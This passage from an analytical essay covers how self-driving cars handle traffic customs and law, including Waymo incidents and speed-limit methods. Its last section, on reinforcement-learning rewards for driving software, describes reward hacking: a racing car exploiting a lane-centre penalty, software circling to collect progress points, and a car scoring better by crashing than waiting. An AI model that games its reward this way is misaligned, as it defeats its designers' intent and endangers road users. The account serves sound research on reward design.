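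In another clip, a driver crossed a four-lane road and squeezed between two Google cars approaching a junction. Chris Urmson, then the project's principal engineer, showed the clip at a conference and got a laugh by asking what the driver could have been thinking. Brown answers that the second Google car had left a safe following distance, which the driver may have read as an invitation. Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist* adds that human drivers generally don't leave such spaces at a red light. Brown accepts that the driver may simply have forced his way in, and the video does not show which explanation is right.

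The third incident happened at a four-way stop. A Google car arrived just before a car on the cross street and edged forward, but not far enough. The other driver took this for hesitation and went first. The Google car braked abruptly, and the driver behind it had to do the same.

Brown later studied 18 hours of footage of self-driving cars from 70 YouTube videos with Mathias Broth and Vinkhuyzen. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), the cars' main problem was yielding, as they often failed to give way at the right moment or to recognise when somebody was giving way to them.

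In one example, the car made both mistakes. A family of four stood at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. As the car slowed, the two adults waved it on, but it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. The family reasonably concluded that it was waiting for them and stepped into the road. Then the car moved off, and they jumped back onto the pavement.

The cars most often responded to anything unusual by stopping, and Brown found that they also stopped in ordinary situations, such as when a traffic cone was slightly out of place. He points out that human drivers clear up misunderstandings with a gesture, the horn or a glance. He says driverless cars can do none of these, although they can sound a horn.

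More recent observations are similar. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that Brown filmed self-driving cars now operating in the United States. At four-way junctions, the cars stopped for a long time, set off at the same moment as somebody else, and stopped again. His colleague Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University rode on self-driving shuttle buses for long periods and filmed them from several angles. She found that sudden stops frustrate people in a hurry, even when stopping is technically the safest behaviour. In her view, human interaction has no "time-out mode", because other people interpret a stop just as they interpret any other movement.

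The same problem recurs over about a decade and across several companies' vehicles, so it is unlikely to be specific to one program. But the recordings provide little evidence of how often it happens, because people choose which videos to upload and the researchers look for moments when something goes wrong. Brown himself wrote in 2017 that Autopilot drove without incident most of the time. The studies also don't compare the vehicles with human drivers, who misread each other at four-way stops too.

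### When custom and law disagree

American drivers often slow to walking pace at a stop sign, look both ways and carry on. This habit, the "California roll", is illegal. In 2020 Tesla built it into a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which required a human driver to supervise. According to Tesla's recall report, the car could pass through a junction without stopping if all of these conditions held:

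- The driver had switched the function on.
- Every approach to the junction had a stop sign.
- The car was travelling at less than 5.6 miles an hour.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less.

These conditions are stricter than the ones most drivers apply when they roll through a stop sign. Even so, after meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in January 2022, Tesla agreed to remove the function and recalled nearly 54,000 cars to do so through a software update. According to the recall notice, entering such a junction without a complete stop may increase the risk of a collision. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function.

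The lack of crashes is a reasonable point in Tesla's favour, but the regulator does not have to wait for a crash. A better argument for the recall is that the most important condition depends on the software detecting people. If the software misses a child at the kerb, that condition appears to hold and the car rolls on, whereas a full stop gives the child, the software and the supervising driver another second or two to react. Other road users also gain little from the custom, because drivers seldom misunderstand a car that stops at a stop sign. Legislators who think the rule too strict can change it, as in Idaho, which has let cyclists treat stop signs as give-way signs since 1982.

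In the incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco in November 2026, by contrast, the car broke an expectation that the law supports. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a video of a driverless Waymo speeding past other traffic and coming dangerously close to a California Highway Patrol car that was trying to break up the traffic. The Waymo then appears to try to pass the patrol cars, and at one point switches on its turn signal.

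Officers call this manoeuvre a traffic break, and use it to hold traffic back from a hazard such as debris or a crash. The officer switches on the patrol car's rear emergency lights, slows down and weaves across all the lanes. California's driver handbook tells drivers to slow down gradually, match the patrol car's speed at a safe distance, and not try to pass it. They should speed up again only after the officer switches off the lights and traffic ahead allows it.

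Following two ordinary rules would be wrong here. Drivers normally pull over and stop when an emergency vehicle comes up behind them with its lights and siren on, but in a traffic break they should stay in their lanes and follow the patrol car. They may also normally overtake a slow vehicle when the next lane is clear. A weaving patrol car leaves one lane after another clear, but a human driver can usually tell that they aren't meant to use these gaps to overtake.

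The turn signal suggests that the software was treating the patrol car as a slow vehicle to overtake, but this is a guess, because the video does not show what the software had detected and the Highway Patrol had not commented when Maxwell wrote. A developer could have read about this particular custom in the handbook.

### The pedestrian and the car that always yields

Charles Fox worries that people will take advantage of a car that always gives way, and better gesture recognition would not remove that worry. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, used game theory to analyse this possibility in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018).

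Suppose a pedestrian wants to cross in front of an approaching car. Each can go or wait. The table below uses invented payoffs, with the pedestrian's first in each pair and the car owner's second. Waiting subtracts 1 from the payoff of whoever waits, and a collision subtracts 1,000 from the pedestrian's payoff and 500 from the car owner's.

| | Car keeps going | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | −1,000, −500 | 0, −1 |
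| Pedestrian waits | −1, 0 | −1, −1 |

The pedestrian does best to step out if the car is going to yield and to wait if it isn't, so the choice depends on how likely the car is to keep going. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss from stepping out is 1, the same as the loss from waiting. Waiting is better at any higher probability, and human drivers are careless often enough that most people wait.

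A car that always yields removes this risk. Pedestrians who know this can step out whenever they like, delaying the car each time. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to behave with impunity and that automated vehicles would make slow progress in cities. He also saw a possible benefit, because this might encourage neighbourhoods designed around pedestrians.

People have behaved this way to some extent, including the pedestrians who knowingly obstructed automated minibuses in a trial. In San Francisco in 2024, a passenger filmed two men who stood in front of her Waymo and asked for her phone number while the car waited. Some of Brown's clips show drivers doing something similar, tailgating Google's cars to urge them through junctions.

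But pedestrians do not always take priority. The family at the kerb waved the car on, although it would have stopped for them anyway. Tennant and colleagues cite research showing that pedestrians hurry over crossings even when they have the right of way. The model leaves out courtesy and assumes that the pedestrian knows what the car will do. With these payoffs, somebody who thinks there is even a 1 in 500 chance that the car has not detected them should wait.

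A developer could try to restore the balance without threatening to hit anyone. In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox add proxemics, the study of personal space, to the game. If a car edges close to a pedestrian and the discomfort lowers their utility by 2, stepping out becomes worse than waiting, even though the car would never cause a collision. The drawback is that the car would have to intimidate people on purpose. This would probably bother a frail or blind pedestrian much more than a teenager who blocks cars for fun.

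Waymo has already made its cars more assertive because overly passive ones disrupted traffic, according to the Wall Street Journal in 2025. The effect on other road users depends on the kind of assertiveness. A car that sets off promptly when its turn comes at a four-way stop takes no one else's turn and is easier for others to predict, which addresses the hesitation that Brown filmed. A car that keeps rolling towards someone who has begun to cross is competing with them for the same space, and only this kind of assertiveness changes the pedestrian's payoffs.

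### Imitate, obey or choose

Some philosophers have suggested that automated vehicles should drive more like people, or that people should drive more like automated vehicles. Tennant and colleagues think such distinctions look hopeless because roads are so complicated. Developers still have to decide what a car does at a stop sign, and there are good arguments for several policies.

A developer could train the car to imitate local drivers. It would then creep at junctions in California and treat a flash of the headlights as an invitation to go in Britain, without anyone having to write these customs down. Other road users would also find the car easier to predict.

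The objections to imitation are serious. Paardekooper, a researcher quoted in TNO's *Is it safe for self-driving cars to hit the road yet?* (2024), argues that a system can learn examples of human behaviour in traffic but can't derive the traffic rules from them, so it can't reason about a situation it has never seen. Traffic breaks illustrate the danger, because recordings of ordinary driving show drivers overtaking thousands of slow vehicles and include very few slow vehicles that drivers must not overtake. However, Paardekooper may underestimate newer systems, and a developer can add explicit rules to a learned system.

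Imitating human drivers also reproduces their bad driving. In *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?*, Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst (2021) note the argument that automated vehicles will have to drive differently from people, because otherwise they would not improve safety.

Human drivers also do not yield to everybody equally. Tennant and colleagues cite evidence that drivers are less likely to yield to pedestrians from some racial groups, and that in some places drivers of expensive cars yield less often. The evidence on race comes from an experiment that Goddard and colleagues ran at a crossing in Portland, Oregon, and published in 2015. Black pedestrians waited about 32% longer than white pedestrians, and twice as many cars passed them before one stopped.

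A system trained on recordings of such drivers could learn the same pattern even if nobody labelled the pedestrians by race, because the camera images contain the relevant cues. Developers can test for this and correct it, for example by requiring the car to yield at the same distance whoever is waiting. Making that correction means judging part of local custom to be wrong instead of simply imitating it.

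Alternatively, the car could obey the written law and leave other road users to adapt. The advantage is that legislators made the law in public and it is the same for every pedestrian. This approach also fits the regulator's position on rolling stops.

Custom does adapt, but not always towards the law. Tennant and colleagues quote the historian Peter Norton's account of American streets in the 1920s, where most people on foot gave up the roadway to cars "as a matter of practical necessity", because the cars could hurt them. If cars always stop, pedestrians might reclaim the roadway, as Millard-Ball predicted. In the meantime, some of the burden of strict compliance falls on people who never chose it, such as the driver who had to brake behind the hesitating Google car.

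The law also leaves many questions open, such as how far to creep at a four-way stop or how soon to accept an offer from an oncoming driver. A developer can follow custom in such cases without breaking any rule, so strict compliance and following custom conflict less often than they seem to.

The most defensible policy is to decide norm by norm, asking whether the norm breaks the law, who bears the risk, and what happens if others expect the car to follow it and it doesn't. The car should clearly creep, because creeping is lawful and other drivers misread a car that doesn't do it. It should not make rolling stops, which are illegal and put the risk on anyone the software has failed to detect. It should not copy unequal yielding, whether or not that is legal, and it must respect a traffic break.

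An automated car can recognise a custom without practising it. In Britain, it should interpret a headlight flash from an oncoming driver as probably meaning that the driver is letting it through, and it could wait for that driver to slow down before relying on the signal. It doesn't have to flash its own headlights to let others through, which the Highway Code advises against.

Someone has to decide how automated vehicles should handle each norm, which takes a lot of work. Ricci and colleagues held focus groups and online discussions around Bristol, and found that people wanted to know how automated vehicles would overtake a cyclist, settle priority with a pedestrian at a junction without signals, or edge out into heavy traffic. Developers and official reviews were concentrating on rare cases and exceptions. Bristol's residents could help set the priorities for Bristol, but decisions made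 for one city may not apply in another. A company that has decided how its cars should creep forward at four-way stops in San Francisco will find few such junctions in Bristol, and will have to work out how they should behave at mini-roundabouts.

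## How roads, signals and kerbs carry the rules

Many driving rules depend on physical objects. "Stop at a red light" refers to a lamp, and "keep to the limit" refers to a number on a pole. The solid line that prevents the automated car from passing the delivery van is there because an engineer decided to paint it. A British mini-roundabout is little more than a white circle painted on the road. Drivers must go round it and give way to traffic from the right. If a council resurfaces the junction and leaves out the circle and its signs, it becomes an unmarked crossroads where nobody has priority, even though the law hasn't changed.

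Engineers call signs, signals and road markings traffic control devices. In the United States, the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD) sets the national standard for them. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) issued the current edition, *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), through the regulation *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2023). The manual now includes driving automation systems among the users that a device can address.

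### Where signals and stop signs go

An engineer considering a traffic signal first checks the "warrants", numerical thresholds for measures such as traffic volume, pedestrians crossing and recent crashes. The engineer then studies the junction itself, because a signal in the wrong place can make it less safe. The warrants were a requirement (a "Standard" in the manual) until 2023 and are now a recommendation ("Guidance"). An agency may install a signal that meets no warrant if its study shows that the junction will work better or more safely. Engineers decide on stop signs in much the same way, using traffic volumes, crash records and how far drivers can see along the crossing road.

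The warrants are proxy metrics for need, and they can miss need or be gamed. One counts the crashes at a junction over one or three years, and some commenters on the draft objected that it responds only after people have crashed. A count of pedestrians leaves out people who avoid a road because it is too dangerous to cross, and researchers are studying how to include them. FHWA complains that some agencies have got round the warrants by installing a pedestrian-crossing device with lower thresholds and operating it as a full signal.

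### Letting drivers set the speed limit

State laws set default speed limits for classes of road. An agency that wants a different limit on a particular stretch must carry out an engineering study. Engineers have traditionally relied on one number from that study, the 85th-percentile speed. This is the speed that 85% of vehicles travel at or below when traffic is flowing freely.

Suppose an engineer measures ten cars on a street with a 30 mph limit, and their speeds are 27, 29, 30, 31, 32, 33, 34, 36, 38 and 43 mph. (A real study would measure many more cars.) Eight of the ten (80%) are travelling at 36 mph or less, and nine (90%) at 38 mph or less. *Setting Speed Limits*, a guide from the Institute of Transportation Engineers, explains that the engineer plots these cumulative percentages and reads off the speed at 85%, which here is 37 mph, halfway between 36 and 38.

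Rounding to the nearest 5 gives a new limit of 35. Seven of the ten drivers were breaking the old limit and only three are breaking the new one, although nobody has slowed down. If the higher limit encourages everyone to drive 3 mph faster, the next study will find an 85th-percentile speed of 40 and recommend raising the limit again. Even if that second increase never happens, the first is circular, because the limit meant to restrain speeding drivers was based partly on their own speeds.

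Salud America!'s *Hit or Miss?* reports safety campaigners' complaint that the method rewards excessive speed and ignores people walking or cycling. The ten measurements would indeed be the same whether the street ran past a warehouse or a primary school.

The method's defenders have several answers. A few reckless drivers have little effect on the result, which would still be 37 mph if the fastest car had been doing 60. Caltrans (2023), a document from California's transport department on the state's version of the manual, says that the 85th percentile represents one standard deviation above the average speed, which marks the upper end of what people consider reasonable. In the example, one standard deviation above the average is about 38 mph. FHWA argues that most drivers should find a limit reasonable, and that a community that wants lower speeds should change the road to slow drivers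 down. It also warns that limits below the median speed tend to produce excessive violations, and the old limit of 30 mph was below the median of 32.5 mph.

This defence explains why a lower speed limit may not slow human drivers, who respond to wide lanes and long views. It doesn't show that 35 is a safe speed for the street. It is also weaker for automated vehicles, because software can keep to 30 on a road that looks built for 45.

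The 11th edition of the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices keeps the 85th-percentile speed but gives it less weight. Agencies must now consider the road's context when they set a limit. Speed measurements, previously a requirement, are now one of six recommended factors. The others are the road's surroundings, physical characteristics, geographic setting, crash history and past speed trends. On urban and suburban arterials, and on rural main streets, engineers should not use the 85th percentile without considering all six. On freeways, expressways and rural highways, the manual still recommends a limit within 5 mph of the 85th percentile once the other factors have been ruled out as reasons for a different limit. FHWA correctly says that no edition required agencies to set limits at the 85th percentile, but this perhaps understates how much engineers relied on it. A revision that took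 effect in March 2026 made only minor technical corrections, according to FHWA (2026).

Some cities want to replace the method on their own streets. NACTO's *MUTCD Update #2 Speed Guide for Members* (2024), from an association of city transport officials, starts from how busy the street is and how often vehicles and people are likely to come into conflict. NACTO's approach still considers speeds, mainly as evidence that the street needs redesigning.

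A developer who programs a car to obey the posted limit may therefore still be following custom indirectly. A large fleet could also change the custom. If the four fastest drivers in the example switched to automated cars that held to 30 mph, the 85th-percentile speed would fall to 31.5 mph and the engineer would leave the limit at 30. If those cars were programmed to do 35 instead, the 85th-percentile speed would be 35 and the engineer would raise the limit, so the tolerance a company wrote into its software would have helped to make that speed legal.

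### The San Francisco blackout

Traffic lights stop working when they lose power. On 20 December 2025, an outage at the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights along major roads.

California law requires drivers who reach a dead signal to stop, then proceed with caution when it is safe, which in practice makes the junction a four-way stop. Waymo had programmed its cars to do the same, and *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout* notes that the cars should therefore have been able to operate normally.

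According to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025), many of the cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and some blocked intersections. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to reach him. Waymo suspended service across the city until Sunday evening.

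Waymo published its explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), three days after the outage. A car that comes to a dark signal may request confirmation from a remote worker of what it should do. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. They requested help at only some of them, but the requests came in a sudden spike. The remote staff fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

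This can happen quickly. Suppose the staff can answer four requests a minute and normally receive one, so there is no queue. If an outage raises the number received to six a minute, the queue grows by two every minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait 15 minutes for an answer. (Waymo has not published the real figures.) Stranded cars can also block the cars behind them, causing more requests. An analysis from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that cars may need to be released in a particular order. That is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

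Asking for confirmation was a sensible precaution for one car. A working signal whose lamps are hidden or washed out by the sun can look much like one without power, and a car that mistook it for a dead signal might drive through a red light. But the precaution worked only while few cars needed it at once. Waymo says it introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment, that they had been effective in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Of the three kinds of fault, this was a fault in the specification for the fleet, which testing a single car at a single dead signal would not have revealed because the rule was right for one car.

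Waymo responded with a software update that gives its cars information about regional power outages. This should reduce how often the cars need to request confirmation, because a signal that looks dark is much more likely to have lost power if the whole neighbourhood has. The company also promised to revise its emergency procedures, coordinate with the mayor's office and update its training for emergency services.

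Waymo credibly explains the mechanism but gives an incomplete account of the harm. It counted the 7,000 crossings itself and did not say how many cars got stuck or for how long. It attributed the gridlock mainly to the outage, which is plausible because human drivers also struggle when hundreds of junctions become four-way stops. Removing the confirmation step may not be enough, because Brown's recordings show self-driving cars hesitating at ordinary four-way stops.

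The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, generally supports the industry but was not satisfied. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours. KQED (2026) reports that Lurie then wrote to California's transport secretary about both events, arguing that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough".

### Stopping at the kerb

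A robotaxi also has to obey rules about where it may stop, which are mostly shown by paint and small signs. Between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, Waymo's cars received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco.

The figure comes from Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026), which used data from the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency. The local news site counted 4,178 tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 up to 19 July 2026, and put the fines at $957,008 up to 17 July. Other accounts also end the ticket count on 17 July, which makes little difference. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) repeated the total and credited Gazetteer SF. Gazetteer SF's average of more than 106 tickets a week is slightly high, because the period is nearly 81 weeks long, which gives about 103.

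Waymo received only 589 tickets in 2024, but its fleet has grown a lot since. Ticket totals don't show how often its cars stop illegally, because nobody has published the number of stops and parking officers see only some of them. They also don't show whether robotaxis are worse than human taxi drivers, who can move on when they see an officer coming.

*Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that the most common offence, with 2,038 tickets, was stopping in a space reserved for a particular type of vehicle, such as a tour bus. Other offences included obstructing traffic, double parking and blocking bike lanes. Officers issued 577 tickets at a single address near Fisherman's Wharf, 369 at another two blocks away, and 288 on one short street in the Financial District. These three places account for about 15% of the total, so random mistakes don't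 fully explain the problem.

The legal rules for where a taxi may stop are fairly precise. It must stop within 12 inches of the kerb and away from fire hydrants, and it must keep out of bus stops, driveways, bike lanes and red-painted zones. But parked cars often fill the legal spaces. According to The Washington Times (2025), a robotaxi will typically use a restricted zone if the only alternative is a busy road or a place far from the passenger's destination.

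If the nearest legal space is 200 metres past the address, a healthy adult can walk back in under three minutes, but someone with a walking frame may not manage the distance. If the car stops at the bus stop outside the door instead, the next bus may have to stop away from the kerb, and a wheelchair user on board may be unable to get off. If it stops in the bike lane, cyclists have to move out into traffic. A developer can specify "stop as close as is legal" perfectly and still provide a service that some passengers can't use.

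Herger, who writes in favour of robotaxis, blames how cities allocate kerb space. He argues that they give too much of it to private cars that sit unused 95% of the time, and that San Francisco should provide more room for shared vehicles instead of fining them. He has a point, but it doesn't entitle a company to take space from buses and cyclists in the meantime.

Austin provides a rough comparison. *Waymo's Robotaxis Have A Parking Problem* (Dnistran, 2026) reports 83 citations there since 2024 for a fleet of about 200 cars, or less than half a ticket per car. In San Francisco, Waymo received about seven per car, even counting all 1,200 vehicles it now has in the Bay Area. The driving software is presumably similar in both cities, so much of the difference probably comes from the streets and enforcement. Software may still be at fault in particular places. The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking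 in tow-away zones in Austin* counts 64 tow-away violations and suggests that a system-level bug may be the cause.

Fines give Waymo only a weak reason to change. The average San Francisco ticket cost about $115. If officers ticketed one in every hundred illegal stops (an invented rate), each illegal stop would cost Waymo about $1.15 on average, which it could easily add to the fare. A planner that weighed this cost against the passenger's convenience would treat the ban on stopping in a bike lane as a small fee. Waymo says it is cooperating with the city and learning from its cars' mistakes. It would probably help most if Waymo and the city agreed on pick-up places around the addresses with the most violations, since a few loading bays near Fisherman's Wharf could prevent hundreds of them.

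### Instructions at emergency scenes

At a fire or a crash, the rules can change within minutes, and an officer's gestures may be the only indication of the new ones. An officer's raised hand overrides a green light, and a strip of tape closes a street that maps show as open.

A gesture leaves much unstated, as a crash on 8 May 2026 shows. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which describes the company's filing with the federal safety regulator, a Waymo stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

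People understand that an officer's order to stop lasts until the officer waves them on, but the car behaved as though it lasted only while the officer was in view. An engineer could write the correct rule in temporal logic by requiring the car to stay stopped until it receives a signal to go, although the software would also need to detect when the officer had left without giving one. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November and filed a recall on 19 November. Waymo filed a second recall the same day over closed freeway lanes, and was still working on a remedy for that problem.

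California's 2026 regulations replace some of these gestures with data. Emergency officials can send an electronic geofencing directive, which marks an area on a map that a company's cars must leave or avoid. Software can check whether a car is complying by comparing its position with the boundary, whereas an instruction to keep away from a fire would require the car to recognise the fire and judge how far away to stay.

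Under the same regulations, a company has 30 seconds to answer when emergency services call, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. Companies can face penalties if their cars drive through active emergency zones, and police can issue notices for moving violations. The San Francisco Fire Department had complained repeatedly about driverless cars entering emergency scenes.

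A geofence is a considerable improvement for a fire that will burn all afternoon, but it is less useful in the first few minutes, before anybody has had time to draw one. If the boundary is too small, cars will still block the fire engines' approach, and if it is too large, passengers may be unable to get home. Cars already inside the area need a way out that doesn't cross the firefighters' hoses. A traffic break on a freeway moves along with the patrol car, so a fixed boundary would be out of date almost immediately. Officers will therefore continue to use hand signals, and cars will have to interpret them.

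The 30-second rule covers only response time, so a company could answer every call in ten seconds and still take half an hour to move a car. The hardest test of the rule will be another blackout, when officials would be calling while hundreds of cars were sending requests for help. State Senator Dave Cortese has introduced a bill that would, among other things, limit how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor. In the queue example, doubling the staff would raise capacity to eight requests a minute and prevent a backlog, but most of those workers would have little to do on an ordinary day.

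### Changing the road or changing the vehicle

Road agencies can also make their devices easier for software to read. California's 2026 edition of the manual includes a part on this. Caltrans' *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2026) explains that driving systems tolerate little variation in how devices are designed or applied, because they have a limited ability to fill in missing cues.

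The suggested changes are modest. Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026) recommends that agencies consider:

- lane and edge lines at least 6 inches wide;
- signals in consistent positions along a road;
- attention to the refresh rate of LED signals, which can flicker too fast for people to notice but not for a camera;
- continuous markings where a construction zone begins, and prompt removal of old ones.

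Half-erased lane lines matter because a driving system may follow one into the wrong part of a construction zone. Better markings might have prevented some of Waymo's freeway incidents, but not all. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and that others drove between cones, even though cones are designed to be conspicuous.

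All of these provisions are optional, and most would help human drivers too. NACTO nevertheless asked, unsuccessfully, for the federal part on automated vehicles to be removed. City officials have some reason to be wary, since public agencies pay for the paint and signals while private companies collect the fares. Roads have also changed before to suit a new vehicle, to the detriment of other road users. Gilbert recalls that the idea of a "jaywalker" appeared only after cars had "broken" the existing use of roads, and he expects automated cars to change how roads work again.

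Different remedies for the problems in San Francisco would put the cost on different people:

| Change | Who pays first | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Backup batteries for signals | The city | Everyone at the junction |
| Wider, clearer lane lines | The road agency | Human drivers and automated cars |
| More loading bays | The city, and drivers who lose parking | Taxi passengers, couriers, buses and cyclists |
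| Outage information in the cars | The company | Its passengers and the traffic behind them |
| More remote staff | The company | Its passengers, other traffic and emergency crews |

Changing the vehicles can help on more roads at once, because one software update can reach a whole fleet, whereas a repainted line helps on only one road. It also makes the cars less dependent on the condition of the road. A signal that broadcasts its colour by radio, for example, would help a car whose camera is dazzled by the sun, but in a blackout the radio would fail along with the lamp unless it had a battery. A car that relied on the broadcast would then be worse off than one that could drive without it.

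Cities will never keep every road marking fresh and every signal working, so companies should have to show that their cars can cope with ordinary wear and foreseeable failures. Public spending is easier to justify on clear markings and backup batteries for signals, because both would be worth having without robotaxis. Loading bays are harder to justify because they take kerb space from other users. If a robotaxi company needs bays mainly for its own passengers, it seems fair for the city to charge the company for them and to decide in public which parking spaces to give up.

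## Rewards and scores used to train driving software

Developers who train driving software by reinforcement learning assign points to everything the car does. The software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to collect more points. The formula that awards the points is called the reward function. (Engineers who build planners often write a cost function instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) The formula has to combine progress, comfort, legality and collision avoidance into one number. Most designers use a weighted sum, in which gains elsewhere can outweigh a small penalty for illegal stopping.

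Suppose the formula gives 1 point per kilometre, subtracts 10 per crash and gives 0 for standing still. Driving then scores higher than parking whenever crashes are rarer than one in 10 km. A car that crashes once every 20 km gains 20 points and loses 10 over that distance, for a net score of 10, while a car that crashes every 5 km gains 5 and loses 10, for a net score of −5.

The designer may have picked 10 because it looked large next to 1, without thinking about crash rates. The software will still treat one crash every 11 km as acceptable. If the formula also subtracts 0.1 for each hard stop, the penalty for one crash equals the penalty for 100 hard stops. If the formula leaves out hard stops, there is no penalty for them.

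### Eight checks on published rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 research papers. They included all 13 papers on reinforcement learning for automated driving that they found in leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and six from respected venues that specialise in automated driving. They arbitrarily chose ten of the 19 for close study and wrote to the researchers for missing details. They then applied eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

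| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | Does the reward pay for behaviour as well as outcomes? | 13 of 19 did, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | Does it rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How often may the car crash before parking is better? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
| Loopholes | Has the software learned to exploit the reward? | One mild case |
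| Missing outcomes | Does it leave out something that matters? | No count |
| Double counting | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did designers adjust the reward until the car drove well? | All 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | Did the paper omit part of the specification? | 9 of 10 |

The second check compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. It didn't apply to one of the ten papers, because collisions were impossible in that paper's task. The reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre and subtracted 0.00002 for total collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimated that a car that crashed 500 metres into its journey would score 501, while a parked car would score 0. Of the seven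 rewards that failed the check, only one was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the risk at which a reward rates driving and parking equally. If $G$ is the total number of points for a drive and $p$ is the probability of finishing it without a crash, the indifference point is the $p$ that solves:

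$$G_{parked} = p\,G_{success} + (1-p)\,G_{crash}$$

One of these rewards trained a car to cross a junction about 20 metres wide. It gave 1 point for getting across and subtracted 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful crossing took about four seconds and scored 0.8, a crash halfway scored −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second limit scored −1. Crossing and waiting have the same expected score when the probability of a successful crossing is $p = 0.835$. That is about five successful crossings per crash, or one crash every 0.11 km. For the other reward, the break-even rate was one crash every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is still 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash, which implies that those drivers crash about once every 2,000 km. To make even their crash rate the break-even point, the junction reward would need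 a crash penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and a junction is more dangerous than an average stretch of road. But the rewards miss the human standard by such large factors that better estimates would hardly change the conclusion.

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) also point out in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that, when delay is penalized, a car stuck behind an obstacle may score better by hitting it than by waiting. This could happen behind the delivery van under another of the ten rewards, which subtracted 0.1 for every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision. Ten seconds of waiting would subtract as much as hitting the van, and the crash would end the episode, so the delay penalties would stop.

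Designers have a practical reason for keeping crash penalties low. Software crashes constantly when it starts learning, so under a heavy penalty its best option is not to move. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that cars barely moved when the reward consisted only of a collision penalty. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, or starting with software that already drives reasonably well, though both methods require the designer to decide what the true value is.

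### Paying for behaviour instead of results

A car that drives at random almost never reaches its destination, so it learns very little from a reward given only for arrival. Designers therefore add points for behaviour they expect to help, which is called reward shaping. In the papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, designers rewarded cars for overtaking and penalised them for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or not steering straight.

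Each of these is a rule of thumb that sometimes favours the wrong action. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In one reward, an overtake earned 0.5 points, a lane change lost 0.25 and a collision lost 10, so 40 overtakes with one lane change each would offset a crash. The mild loophole in the table came from the racing game. Its designers penalised distance from the middle of the track, and they acknowledged that the car kept to the middle even where another line would have been faster.

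In other applications of reinforcement learning, software has learned to go round in circles, collecting the same progress points on each lap. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a remedy in which the designer assigns a value to every situation, such as minus the distance to the destination, and awards only the change in that value. A car then earns points by approaching its destination and loses the same number by moving away, so a full circle earns nothing. They proved that shaping of this kind does not change which behaviour is best. Eight of the ten papers studied closely used shaping, but none stated the true reward separately or discussed such a guarantee.

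Knox and colleagues probably found no disastrous loopholes because designers tuned their rewards by trial and error, and would have changed the formula if they had seen a car driving in circles. But this tuning also fits the reward to one training method and one set of test roads. If the designers train the software for longer or test it elsewhere, the same reward weights may produce quite different driving.

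### What later rewards have corrected

Later designers have corrected some of these faults, but not consistently. Abouelazm and colleagues found in 2024 that most researchers still simply added up the terms. Many rewards penalised a gentle bump as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed, nine papers left out comfort, and no reward accounted for the driving context, such as the weather or the region. They recommended basing rewards on rulebooks instead. They also found no systematic method for validating a reward except the manual checks of Knox and colleagues.

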